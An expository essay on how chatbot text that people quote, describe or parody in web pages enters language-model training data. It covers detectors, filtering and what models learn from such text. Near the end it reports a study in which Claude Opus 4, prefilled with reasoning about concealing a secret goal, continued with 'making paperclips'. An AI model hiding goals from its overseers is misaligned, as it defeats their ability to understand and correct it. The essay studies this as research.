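# Quoted and Discussed Chatbot Outputs in Human-Written Documents

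## How chatbot text reaches training data, and what a human-only filter is for

People quote chatbots in newspaper columns, argue about their answers on forums and imitate them in fiction. Companies that build language models collect these pages from the web, along with billions of others, and train new models on them. Some developers would prefer to train only on text that people wrote. These pages are awkward for those developers because a person wrote each page but included a chatbot's words.

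Suppose a newspaper columnist asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether her daughter should use it for homework, and quotes 60 tokens of the reply in a column of about 1,000 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) She wrote the other 940 tokens herself, so the column is 94% human by token count, and her editor would certainly consider it human text. But someone who had promised to keep ChatGPT's output out of a training set would let in 60 tokens of it by including the column.

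### From a web page to a document

A language model predicts the next token by outputting a probability distribution over possible tokens, given the tokens before it (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". In training, the model runs over real text and receives a penalty of −log p at each position, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time.

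The model makes about 1,000 of these predictions on the column, and each of ChatGPT's 60 tokens counts as much as each of the columnist's. The quotation marks and the words "ChatGPT replied" are also just tokens that the model predicts and uses to predict later ones.

Training text comes mostly from web crawls, in which a program visits pages, saves them and follows their links to more pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawls, but many datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive that goes back to 2007. Its April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, the web write-up of the 15-trillion-token dataset that Penedo and colleagues built at Hugging Face.

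The crawler saves each page as HTML, including menus and cookie notices, so a second program has to extract the main text. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions of its pages, but Penedo and colleagues found that these kept too many menus. They ran their own extractor on the HTML instead, and models trained on the result did better. Extraction produces one string of plain text per page, called a document. It keeps a typed quotation from a chat intact but drops a screenshot of the same chat, along with all other images. It may also remove formatting such as a grey box that showed readers where ChatGPT's words began.

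The FineWeb team then dropped adult sites by web address, kept pages that a classifier judged to be English, and applied rules against low-quality and repetitive text, which left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Removing near-copies within each crawl cut that to 20 trillion, and some further rules cut it to 15 trillion. A well-edited newspaper column should pass all of these steps, none of which checks who wrote the page.

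### From a document to an assistant

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses these trillions of tokens. It starts from random weights and produces a base model, which continues a recipe, a column or a chat log in whatever way the text so far suggests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and a pretrained model learned from these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning made ChatGPT more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly.

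The assistant still only predicts tokens, so something in the text has to show that it is the assistant's turn. Software adds this signal by putting the conversation into a fixed format, called the chat template, before the model processes it. One marker goes before the user's words, and another marks the start of the assistant's turn, where the model begins generating text. Post-training repeats this format so often that the model reliably produces assistant-like text after the second marker.

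The system prompt contains instructions that a developer places before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. It can include the model's name and maker, which the model can copy when a user asks what it is. Otherwise, the answer has to come from training, either from post-training examples about the model's identity, if the developer wrote any, or from whatever pretraining made likely at that point in a conversation with an AI. In the latter case, the model could give another company's name.

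In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI said that the model overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it is a language model trained by OpenAI. People who pasted ChatGPT's early answers onto web pages were therefore likely to include OpenAI's name.

### What a detector returns

A developer who wants only human text can screen for it with an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model produced a text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Open Pangram is a language model further trained to tell human from AI writing. Binoculars needs no such training and relies on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for language models to predict, because machine-written text tends to be predictable. Both detectors infer authorship from patterns in wording that people sometimes use too.

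Detectors usually output a score, which a threshold turns into a label for the whole text. Some offer finer classes. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists one scheme that runs from human through light and moderate assistance to fully AI-generated.

Others estimate what share of the text a model produced. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) calls the true share, counted in tokens, the AI token ratio. For the column it is 60 over 1,000, or 6%. A share that small is hard to estimate accurately. *HACo-Det* (2025) compared ten methods' estimates with the true share of AI-written sentences in each document. The best method, a fine-tuned classifier, was off by 1.8 percentage points. The other nine were off by between 10.7 and 29.1 points, which is more than the column's entire 6% share.

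Detectors also produce false positives. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran Open Pangram over Common Crawl pages for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. It flagged 1.1% of .com pages in crawls from early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Some of those pages may contain older kinds of machine text, but most were presumably flagged by mistake. Researchers estimating the total amount of AI text can subtract a known error rate (Visokay and colleagues do roughly this, with more complex statistics), but that correction doesn't help a filter, which has to classify each page individually.

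Most pipelines make that decision once per document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, observe that most work on data selection operates at a coarser grain than the token. This is partly because crawling and extraction deliver whole documents, and the steps that remove copies or poor-quality pages already work on them in that form. Computing time is another reason. To build an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a language model grade about half a million pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier on the grades, and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU-hours. Removing pages that scored below 3 discarded 92% of the data. A human-only filter works the same way, but scores pages on whether a human wrote them.

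Cutting out a passage is harder than dropping the whole document. It requires labels for individual tokens, which are expensive to produce, and the surrounding text makes less sense once the passage is gone. Detection research has mostly not pushed toward filtering by passage. Dycke and colleagues note that many papers assume each text has a single author and give the entire document one label, often without specifying how much AI text a document must contain to be labeled AI. Builders of image generators also filter whole items. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that shrank from about 5 billion images to 3 billion after the removal of duplicates and images that an in-house detector classified as AI-generated.

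### Why anyone wants human-only data

One motive for a human-only filter is to keep other assistants' names and habits out of a new model. In 2023 a user of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a screenshot in which it declined a request by citing OpenAI's policy. According to The Hindu, Igor Babuschkin, who had worked on Grok, replied that the web is full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a similar statement from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that it added no synthetic data when pretraining its V3-Base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of a later paper much the same,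 and added that most other language models are in the same position. Both companies were answering suspicions that they had copied from OpenAI on purpose, so both had a motive to blame the web, and neither statement amounts to a test of that explanation.

Chatbot habits matter even when they reach a newer model without the chatbot's name. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones through the web. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes this problem in the post-training of talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford write that ready-made chat data would have built in modern expectations of how a chat assistant should behave, so they made their own from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to judge talkie's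 answers, and one version answered in listicles after that stage.

Other developers worry about training models on text about AI, whoever wrote it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI systems in the training data affects how a model later behaves. The paper tests this by using a list of telltale terms to filter such discussion out of a version of its corpus, and the list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. A filter like that would remove the column because it is about AI. A human-only filter would not remove it for that reason, and if it judges by the byline, it would keep the quotation too.

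The argument from quality is weaker than it sounds. Hugging Face trained 192 small models, two on each of 96 crawls, and some of the most recent crawls gave the strongest results, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT were much more common in them. The team concluded only that AI text does not seem to do drastic harm at that scale, and left open whether this holds for much larger training runs.

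### After November 2022

One way to get human text without a detector is to use old text. The usual cutoff is ChatGPT's public release on November 30, 2022. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written company blogs, took its 2,250 human posts from archive snapshots dated between 2008 and 2022. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used much older text in *A Language Model from 1913*.

A commercial developer who stopped collecting text at ChatGPT's release would give up more than three and a half years of the web compared with the latest training cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026. Sorting a recent crawl by date is not much help, because Pew Research Center found that only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code.

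The amount of chatbot text on the web has grown quickly. Hugging Face tracked words and phrases such as "delve" and "as a large language model" across crawls and found them roughly level until early 2023, then rising steeply. People who quote or mock ChatGPT also use the second phrase, so the count mixes chatbot writing with writing about chatbots. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. In a Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of such text on 10% of English-language pages in July, and on over a third of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release. The Pew study counted pages flagged by one detector, whereas Visokay's team corrected for detector errors in both directions and weighted their sample to match the whole crawl, which may explain much of the gap. An audit cited by Visokay and colleagues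 detected AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. None of these figures includes a separate count of pages like the column, where a person did the writing and quoted a chatbot.

A model can learn from short passages that differ from the rest of a document. The makers of talkie filtered their corpus document by document for anachronisms, but the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues name modern introductions and footnotes in old books as one way such knowledge can get in. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words.

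Does chatbot text inside a person's document, like the columnist's 60 tokens, explain why other companies' models identify themselves as ChatGPT? And can a filter that keeps or drops whole documents, based on whether a person wrote them, remove such text?

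## Quotation, description and parody: what counts as an embedded chatbot output

People use "AI-written" to mean either that a language model produced the words or that the words sound like an AI talking. If a student hands in a ChatGPT essay under her own name, her teacher will read the model's words as hers. In a comedian's sketch about a chatbot, the audience hears a chatbot talking even though the comedian wrote every word.

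For any passage, it helps to ask separately who produced the words and who a reader would take to be speaking. The answers combine in four ways.

| | Reader takes the author to be speaking | Reader takes a chatbot to be speaking |
|---|---|---|
| **A person produced the words** | Ordinary human prose, including described output | Parodied output |
| **A chatbot produced the words** | Pasted output | Quoted output, transcripts |

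Quoted output is chatbot text that an author reproduces word for word and presents as the chatbot's. A transcript, which is a record of a chatbot conversation that someone posts with little or no text of their own, also counts as quoted output. Parodied output is text that a person writes in imitation of a chatbot. Described output is a person's account of what a chatbot said, whether they report, paraphrase or dispute it. Pasted output is chatbot text that a person publishes as if they had written it.

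Embedded output is a chatbot's words, or an account or imitation of them, inside a document that a person wrote. It usually takes the form of quotation, description or parody. A chatbot's paragraph pasted into an otherwise human-written essay also counts, although readers can't see where the chatbot's words begin.

The boxes apply to passages, so one document can have passages in several boxes. The newspaper column about homework has 940 tokens in the top left box and 60 in the bottom right.

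Most measurements of AI text concern only who produced it. Visokay and colleagues, for instance, define AI-generated text as text generated or revised with a language model, which includes a ghostwritten sales page and a quoted chatbot reply but not the comedian's sketch. A model in training, by contrast, can learn who is supposed to be speaking from the words "ChatGPT replied" in the text. But no label identifies who actually produced the next sentence, so the model would have to infer that from the wording, as a detector does.

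### Use and mention

The philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it helps here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with the name "Jim". Someone who writes that Jim went to Paris is using the name to talk about a person, while someone who writes that "Jim" has three letters is mentioning it, because the sentence is about the word.

A chatbot that answers a request with "I can't help with that" is using those words to refuse. If the columnist then writes that ChatGPT answered "I can't help with that", she is mentioning the words to tell her readers about the refusal, not refusing anything herself.

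Philosophers also distinguish several ways of reporting words, and each has an obvious chatbot version:

- Pure quotation talks about an expression itself, as in: ChatGPT overuses the word "delve".
- Direct quotation gives somebody's words, as in: ChatGPT said, "Ask her teacher first."
- Indirect quotation gives only the content, as in: ChatGPT told me to check with the school.
- Mixed quotation puts some of the original words inside an indirect report, as in: ChatGPT said that I should "ask her teacher" before anything else.

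Direct and mixed quotation of a chatbot count as quoted output, while indirect quotation counts as described output. Pure quotation usually does too, since a person who complains about "delve" is discussing how chatbots write and hasn't copied the word from a particular answer.

In a direct quotation, replacing a word with a synonym can make the sentence false. "Bachelor" has eight letters, for example, but "unmarried man" doesn't, even though the two expressions mean the same thing. In an indirect report, an author can generally use synonyms without making the sentence false. Because she chooses her own words, even a faithful indirect report adds no chatbot tokens to the document.

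A quotation also contains the thing it refers to. The word "lobsters" contains no lobsters, as the Stanford entry points out, but a quotation of the word contains the word. This is the main reason quoted output matters for training data. When a journalist quotes ChatGPT, its words appear on the page, and a model trained on that page is trained to predict them, whether she agreed with them or was making fun of them.

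Mixed quotation blurs the distinction because an author can use and mention the same words at once. Suppose the columnist writes that parents should treat the chatbot as "a patient but unreliable tutor", to borrow ChatGPT's phrase. She is attributing the phrase to ChatGPT and also using it to give advice. Newspapers often do this, so anyone who builds a classifier to separate use from mention has to decide how to handle such sentences.

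Scare quotes are a harder case. A writer who puts "sexting" in quotation marks is marking the word as other people's, not quoting anyone in particular. A blogger could do the same with "happy to help!" in a post about his landlord, and the phrase would sound like a chatbot even though no chatbot had produced it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quotation covers five families of theory and describes disagreement as the norm, even about which facts a theory should explain. We can sort training documents without resolving this disagreement, because sorting them depends on where the words came from. That is a question of fact, though it can be hard to answer.

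### Six example documents

The rest of the argument uses the six invented documents below as examples. The last column gives each one's AI token ratio.

| Document | What it is | Chatbot text in it | AI token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Newspaper column about ChatGPT and homework | Quoted output, 60 of 1,000 tokens | 0.06 |
| B | Forum post asking whether ChatGPT's answer is right | Quoted output, 100 of 150 tokens | 0.67 |
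| C | Review of a chatbot that only paraphrases it | Described output | 0 |
| D | Human parody that opens "As an AI language model" | Parodied output | 0 |
| E | Short story with an invented chatbot | Parodied output | 0 |
| F | Article pasted from ChatGPT under a person's name | Pasted output, the whole text | 1.0 |

In B, someone asks ChatGPT how to save a dying tomato plant, pastes the reply into a gardening forum and asks whether it is any good. Although B is clearly a harder case than A, it counts as a human document with a chatbot's words embedded in it, because a person decided to post it, wrote the question that gives the post its purpose, and is addressing the forum. A majority vote over tokens would instead label the post AI text, since the person wrote only 50 of them.

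C is a review by someone who used a chatbot for a month and reports that it apologised too often and invented a restaurant. The reviewer chose every word, so the ratio is 0. If the reviewer had quoted even one short phrase from the chatbot, the ratio would be slightly above 0.

The term "parodied" covers the chatbot's lines in E because a person wrote them as the speech of a chatbot. The word is odd here, since the author of a story about a care-home chatbot may not be mocking anything, and the character may sound nothing like ChatGPT. Unlike D, which borrows a phrase that real chatbots used, E may contain no such phrase.

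F is included for contrast. It has the most chatbot text of the six, but a reader would see only an article with somebody's name at the top. D sounds the most obviously like a chatbot, but it contains no chatbot text. A developer who wants to remove model-written text should therefore drop F and keep D. D might matter more than F to a developer who worries that a new model will learn to introduce itself as somebody else's assistant.

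### Hard cases

Suppose the columnist never asked ChatGPT anything and made up the 60 tokens she attributes to it. They count as parodied output because a person wrote them and readers take them to be a chatbot's words, although nobody would call the column a parody. The ratio drops from 0.06 to 0.

The column could be identical in both versions. Her editor could find out which it was by asking to see the chat, but a program that has only the text can at best estimate the answer from the style, and 60 tokens provide little evidence. AI token ratios therefore depend on how a document was produced, and people who build datasets mostly have to estimate them.

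The opposite problem occurs when a novelist asks ChatGPT to write the lines of the invented chatbot in E. These lines don't fit the definition of quoted output, because the novelist attributes them to an imaginary chatbot rather than to ChatGPT. The simplest treatment is to count their tokens as model-produced and accept that the bottom right box of the table includes slightly more than quotation.

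Quoted output is defined as output reproduced "word for word", but journalists don't always quote that way. They remove hesitations, fix grammar and translate. For example, a reporter can write in English that Kant thought concepts without intuitions "are empty", although Kant wrote "sind leer".

Philosophers disagree about how such edits affect the truth of a report. Reimer's *Too Counter-Intuitive to Believe?* starts from the ordinary intuition that if Alice said life is "difficult to understand", then she used those exact words. According to several theories, this intuition is misleading because the quotation marks only suggest that she used those words, and the sentence is true as long as she said something to that effect.

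Tokens can be counted word by word without settling this dispute. If the columnist cuts ChatGPT's reply from 60 tokens to 45, the column has 985 tokens, 45 of them from ChatGPT, and a ratio of about 0.046. If she keeps the length but replaces 5 tokens with her own, 55 remain and the ratio is 0.055. If ChatGPT answered in Spanish and she translated the answer herself, the English tokens are all hers and the ratio is 0, even though the ideas and their order are ChatGPT's. A ratio of 0 therefore doesn't rule out a strong chatbot influence on the text.

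Writers can set off a quotation with italics, bold type or indentation instead of quotation marks, and some use no marks at all. The web page *use and mention* gives the example of a news report in which a president complains that people misunderstand "the word equality", with nothing around "equality". John Stuart Mill also wrote this way.

Human readers can usually recognize a quotation without quotation marks. Some philosophers even hold that the marks are inessential, because what matters is that the speaker is using the words in a quoting way. On that view, "Cats is a noun" is a good sentence as it stands. Others doubt that anyone can mention a word without quotation marks and suspect that such sentences contain hidden ones.

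When a page is turned into training data, the extraction program can remove the author's marks. Suppose the forum shows ChatGPT's tomato advice as an indented block, with the poster's question underneath. If the program drops the indent, the extracted text of B might read as 150 continuous tokens in which someone gives confident advice about tomatoes and then asks whether it is right.

ChatGPT still produced 100 of those tokens, so the ratio stays at 0.67, but the apparent speaker can change. If the words "ChatGPT says" remain, a reader of the plain text can tell where the quotation starts but has to infer from the meaning where it ends. If those words were in a caption that the program removed, the advice becomes pasted output, through no fault of the person who posted it. A web page and the document that a crawler makes from it can therefore belong in different categories. The model trains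 on the document, so the document is what to classify when asking what a model could learn.

**A long transcript with one line of comment.** A post of 3,000 tokens might open with 12 tokens saying that the chatbot argued with the poster for an hour. The rest is the transcript of the argument, in which the poster typed 600 tokens and the chatbot generated 2,388. The AI token ratio is about 0.80, lower than one might expect, because the poster's messages in the transcript are human-written.

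B has a ratio of 0.67, which isn't far off. The amount of human text outside the conversation is a better guide to whether something is a human document with an embedded output or a transcript. The forum post has 50 such tokens out of 150, or 33%, and the poster uses them to ask the forum to do something with the quotation. The long post has 12 out of 3,000, or 0.4%, and would be much the same without them, so it is a transcript. There is no natural cut-off between the two, so anyone who labels documents by hand will need to pick a rule and write it down.

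Filters unrelated to AI keep some transcripts out of the training set. FineWeb discards a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if 12% or fewer end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues found both rules by comparing better and worse web text. A chat full of one-line messages could easily fail either rule, while one with long, well-punctuated answers would pass.

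### What "as an AI language model" proves about a document

The phrase "as an AI language model" seems like an easy way to find chatbot text. Early versions of ChatGPT used it often, and few people had any reason to write it before then. A page that contains the phrase therefore almost certainly includes chatbot language in some form.

The form could be nearly anything, though. A search for the phrase finds D, which opens with it. It also finds A or B if the quoted reply contains the phrase, and F if the person who pasted the article forgot to delete it. It probably misses C and E. The AI token ratios of A, B, D and F range from 0 to 1.0.

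The phrase count that Hugging Face published with FineWeb in 2024 has the same difficulty. The team believed that no foolproof detector of synthetic text existed, so they used seven expressions common in ChatGPT's output as a proxy: "delve", "as a large language model", "certainly!", "dive into", "intertwined", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note". They reasoned that if the amount of synthetic text had not changed, the frequencies of these expressions should have stayed about the same.

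They did until the crawl labelled 2023-14 (the year and week), when the steep rise began. That was in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. A short delay makes sense because a crawl also picks up pages that have been online for years.

Hugging Face cautioned that some documents with these expressions don't come from ChatGPT, and that many documents from ChatGPT contain none of them. The seven expressions also produce different kinds of false positives. "Delve" and "intertwined" are ordinary English, so people who have never used a chatbot contribute to those counts, but hardly anyone uses these words to make fun of one. "As a large language model" is the only expression of the seven in which the speaker identifies itself. Few people would write it in their own voice, but it is the most likely of the seven to appear in quotations and jokes. The list doesn't include "as an AI language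 model", the wording that ChatGPT's critics liked to quote.

Generated text is very likely a large part of the 2023 rise on the web, but the count can't separate it from quotation and mockery.

Later measurements have mostly used detectors instead of phrases. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) applied the Desklib detector to open training datasets, including the educational subset of FineWeb with crawls up to 2025, and averaged its scores by year. The paper describes the sharp trends in later years as consistent with more model-generated text. This caution is appropriate because the web has also been changing in other ways, with documents in these datasets getting longer and easier to compress since 2013.

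Visokay and colleagues applied error-corrected detectors to 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. They estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. The timing of the first jump agrees well with that of Hugging Face's phrases. These are much better estimates of how much text models produce, but they don't measure embedded output separately either.

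### Reading the hits

Finding out what kinds of document contain a phrase requires reading some of them. Yang and Menczer (2023) did this for Twitter in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They were looking for automated accounts that posted whatever ChatGPT sent back. When such an account asks for something that breaks OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT replies with a stock refusal identifying itself as an AI language model, and the account tweets the refusal if nobody checks.

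Yang and Menczer looked for bots by searching tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an ai language model", which returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They examined 100 of the accounts by hand. About 76% (95% interval about 68% to 84%) probably belonged to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output, and the rest were probably bots.

Their categories don't quite match the ones here. A person who posts ChatGPT's output may be quoting it as a joke or passing it off as their own, and the 76% figure doesn't separate the two. The figure is also a share of accounts, whereas a training set would contain tweets, and one bot can post many. Yang and Menczer also warn that nobody can be certain which accounts are bots when the text reads so naturally.

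Pasted output made up a larger share of the hits in academic papers than on Twitter, where suspected bots were about a quarter of the accounts. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a research note from the Harvard Kennedy School's misinformation journal, searched for two other stock phrases, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers. The researchers judged each one by how the text fitted into the paper and whether the authors acknowledged the tool. They suspected deceptive use in 139 (61%), which this taxonomy classes as pasted output. The other 88 presumably declared their use of a chatbot or discussed its answers.

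The two studies used different phrases and counted different things, so the exact gap is not very informative. Its direction is to be expected, because people post chatbot refusals on Twitter when they find them funny or annoying, while there are few good reasons for a paper on, for example, fish farming to include a phrase like "my last knowledge update".

Nobody seems to have published a similar check for a pretraining dataset, although the tools for one exist. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can look up exact phrases in trillions of tokens, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that runs from there to the end. This puts all occurrences of a phrase such as "as an AI language model" next to each other in the sorted list. To count them, the program finds where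 that block starts and ends and subtracts. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, so a search takes very little time even in a huge corpus.

OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion training documents for word-for-word matches to parts of an OLMo model's answer, then shows the user the documents that contain them. This is possible because the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, publishes all of their training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the answer. If OLMo said that it was ChatGPT and the tool found a forum post with the same sentence, the match would prove that the sentence was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from there.

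A researcher who wanted to label hits would also need enough context to tell a quotation from pasted text. OLMoTrace first shows an 80-token snippet around each match and can expand it to 500 tokens. Eighty tokens may not reach back to the words "ChatGPT replied" that would identify a quotation. OLMoTrace also retrieves at most ten documents per match, chosen at random if there are more. That is enough for browsing, but a researcher who wanted a count or a larger sample would have to query the underlying index.

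### Why a raw count is not enough

In an invented example of such a study, a researcher searches a training corpus for "as an AI language model" and finds 40,000 documents. She draws 200 at random and reads each in full. She labels 90 as pasted output, 60 as quoted output, 30 as parody, and 20 as articles that discuss the phrase.

Her estimate of the pasted share is 90/200, or 45%. The usual formula for the standard error of a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.45 × 0.55/200), or about 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 38% to 52%. Across all 40,000 hits, her estimate is therefore 18,000 pasted documents, give or take 2,800.

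She could not have calculated the 45% from the 40,000, because the count combines pasted, quoted, parodied and discussed uses, and any split between them could produce the same total. The count can also rise while the number she cares about falls. If one year's crawl has 10,000 hits, 70% of them pasted, and the next year's has 20,000, 30% of them pasted, the count doubles while the number of pasted documents falls from 7,000 to 6,000. Something like this could happen if people learned to delete the phrase before publishing but went on joking about it.

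Copies also inflate the total. The Google Scholar study found 47 suspect papers on health and the environment at 102 web addresses. FineWeb removes near-copies only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can enter the dataset many times.

Quotations are particularly likely to survive deduplication. FineWeb's method compares the five-word sequences in two documents. If the documents share a fraction s of all the sequences that occur in either, it treats them as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when s is 0.75. Suppose a ChatGPT answer goes viral, and two people each quote the same 100 words of it in a 150-word post. The posts have 96 five-word sequences in common out of 196, so s is about 0.49 and the probability is under 5%, which means both posts will almost certainly stay in the dataset. If a hundred people quoted the answer this way, a search for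 it would return about a hundred hits.

The interval of 38% to 52% accounts only for sampling error. If the researcher recognises all of the pasted text but also mistakes one in five of the other documents for it, the true share p satisfies 0.45 = p + 0.2(1 − p), so p is about 31%, well outside the interval. A second person who labels the same 200 documents independently would reveal some of these mistakes, but both readers could still mistake a good parody for pasted text.

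Even a perfectly labelled sample describes only documents that contain the phrase. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, analysed 500 publications identified mainly by chatbot wording and concluded that they were probably a small fraction of the total. To estimate from her 18,000 documents how many in the corpus contain pasted text, the researcher would need to know how often pasted text contains the phrase. If 1 in 100 documents with pasted text contains it, the corpus has 1.8 million such documents, and if 1 in 1,000 does, it has 18 million. Labelling more hits won't reveal this rate, because every hit contains the phrase.

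## What a model learns from text that quotes or describes a chatbot

Pretraining normally counts the penalty on every token, quoted or not. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_N, the total penalty is

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}).

Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote a token or on whether the author of the document agreed with it.

The terms tend to be smaller for chatbot text because it is more predictable. If the average penalty in the newspaper column about homework is 3 for the columnist's 940 tokens and 2 for ChatGPT's 60, the quotation contributes 120 of a total of 2,940, or about 4%, although it makes up 6% of the tokens. Company names can be an exception. A model trained on few examples of chatbots introducing themselves might give "OpenAI" a probability of 0.01 after "I am a language model trained by", which would make the penalty 4.6.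 Training adjusts the model most strongly on tokens to which it gave a low probability.

### What the frame does

Each term in the sum is conditional on the text before it. In the column, that text includes "ChatGPT replied", which is an example of a frame, the words around a quotation that identify the speaker. Training on the column makes ChatGPT's wording more likely after such a frame. A model that learned this perfectly would write like ChatGPT after "ChatGPT replied" but not in unrelated text such as a recipe.

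Context strongly influences even finished assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their employer Anthropic, produced closing brackets and file metadata when it received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat template. This was apparently because the request looked like a line inside a programming notebook. The model's training to answer requests had little effect without the markers of a conversation.

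Still, chatbot wording can lose its frame in fairly ordinary ways. Newspapers often put the attribution last, as in "'Ask her teacher first,' ChatGPT replied." A model that reads from left to right has to predict the advice before it reaches the speaker's name, although earlier parts of the column may indicate who is speaking. Some documents are too long to process in one piece. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* read 2,048 tokens at a time for most of their training, so the 3,000-token transcript discussed earlier wouldn't fit, and its second part would lack the poster's opening comment. An extraction program can also delete a caption that said where the words came from.

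Training on quoted chatbot text can also affect a model's predictions in other contexts, because the model uses the same weights in all of them. A change that makes a phrase more likely after "ChatGPT replied" also makes it somewhat more likely in contexts that the model represents similarly.

The most important of those similar contexts is a new assistant's chat template, which signals that an AI is about to answer a user, much as the words "ChatGPT replied" do. What a model has learned to associate only with ChatGPT's quoted replies can therefore still affect its answer when someone asks the new assistant for its name. Framing text as a ChatGPT reply is much better at keeping ChatGPT's wording out of recipes than out of other chatbots' answers.

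### Wording, facts and expectations

A model can learn several different things from embedded output, and the six example documents don't all teach the same ones.

The most obvious thing a model learns from these documents is a chatbot's wording. The column (A), the forum post (B) and the pasted article (F) all contain ChatGPT's actual sentences, though the article presents them without surrounding text to introduce them. A model also learns chatbot wording from the parody that opens "As an AI language model" (D), although a person wrote all of it.

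A model can also learn facts about a named chatbot, for instance that OpenAI makes ChatGPT or that ChatGPT apologises too often. The review (C) contains many such facts and has an AI token ratio of 0.

The short story about an invented chatbot (E) contains no facts about any real product and may contain no familiar phrases. It could still affect what a model expects of AI assistants in general, such as whether they are patient with people or secretly plan to get rid of them. To give an example of such an expectation, Marks and colleagues describe writing the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and stopping just before the goal was named. The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a dangerous AI in a well-known thought experiment. They find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's post-training encouraged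 this particular goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI from pretraining.

These kinds of learning don't always occur together. A model can correctly state that OpenAI makes ChatGPT but wrongly introduce itself as ChatGPT. It might be repeating a common sentence or applying what it knows about a famous assistant to itself. The sentence "I am ChatGPT" would look the same in either case.

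### Learning from descriptions alone

A model picks up wording because training rewards it for predicting those tokens. Reading reviews like C could also change how a model behaves, though this is less obvious. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* with seven invented chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model from 2020, on descriptions of these chatbots that contained no examples of their answers. Then they gave it Pangolin's name and a question in English, and checked whether it answered in German.

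After fine-tuning on one description per chatbot, repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model followed the descriptions on at most 6% of test questions. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Training instead on 300 paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT, raised the score to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots doing other tasks, without paraphrases, had no such effect.

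The average of 17% across seven tasks is low, and the tasks only required things GPT-3 could already do. But larger models did better, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3. The models also needed paraphrases, and people on the web describe ChatGPT in many different wordings, which is much closer to the paraphrased condition than to 300 copies of one sentence. Many thousands of reviews like C might change a model's behaviour a lot, though a single one would probably have little effect.

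Models found it easier to state a fact than to act on it. Even the smallest models learned to say what Pangolin does. Acting on the fact was harder when the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant from a company called Latent, because the model had to combine information from two documents. The best score in that case was 9%.

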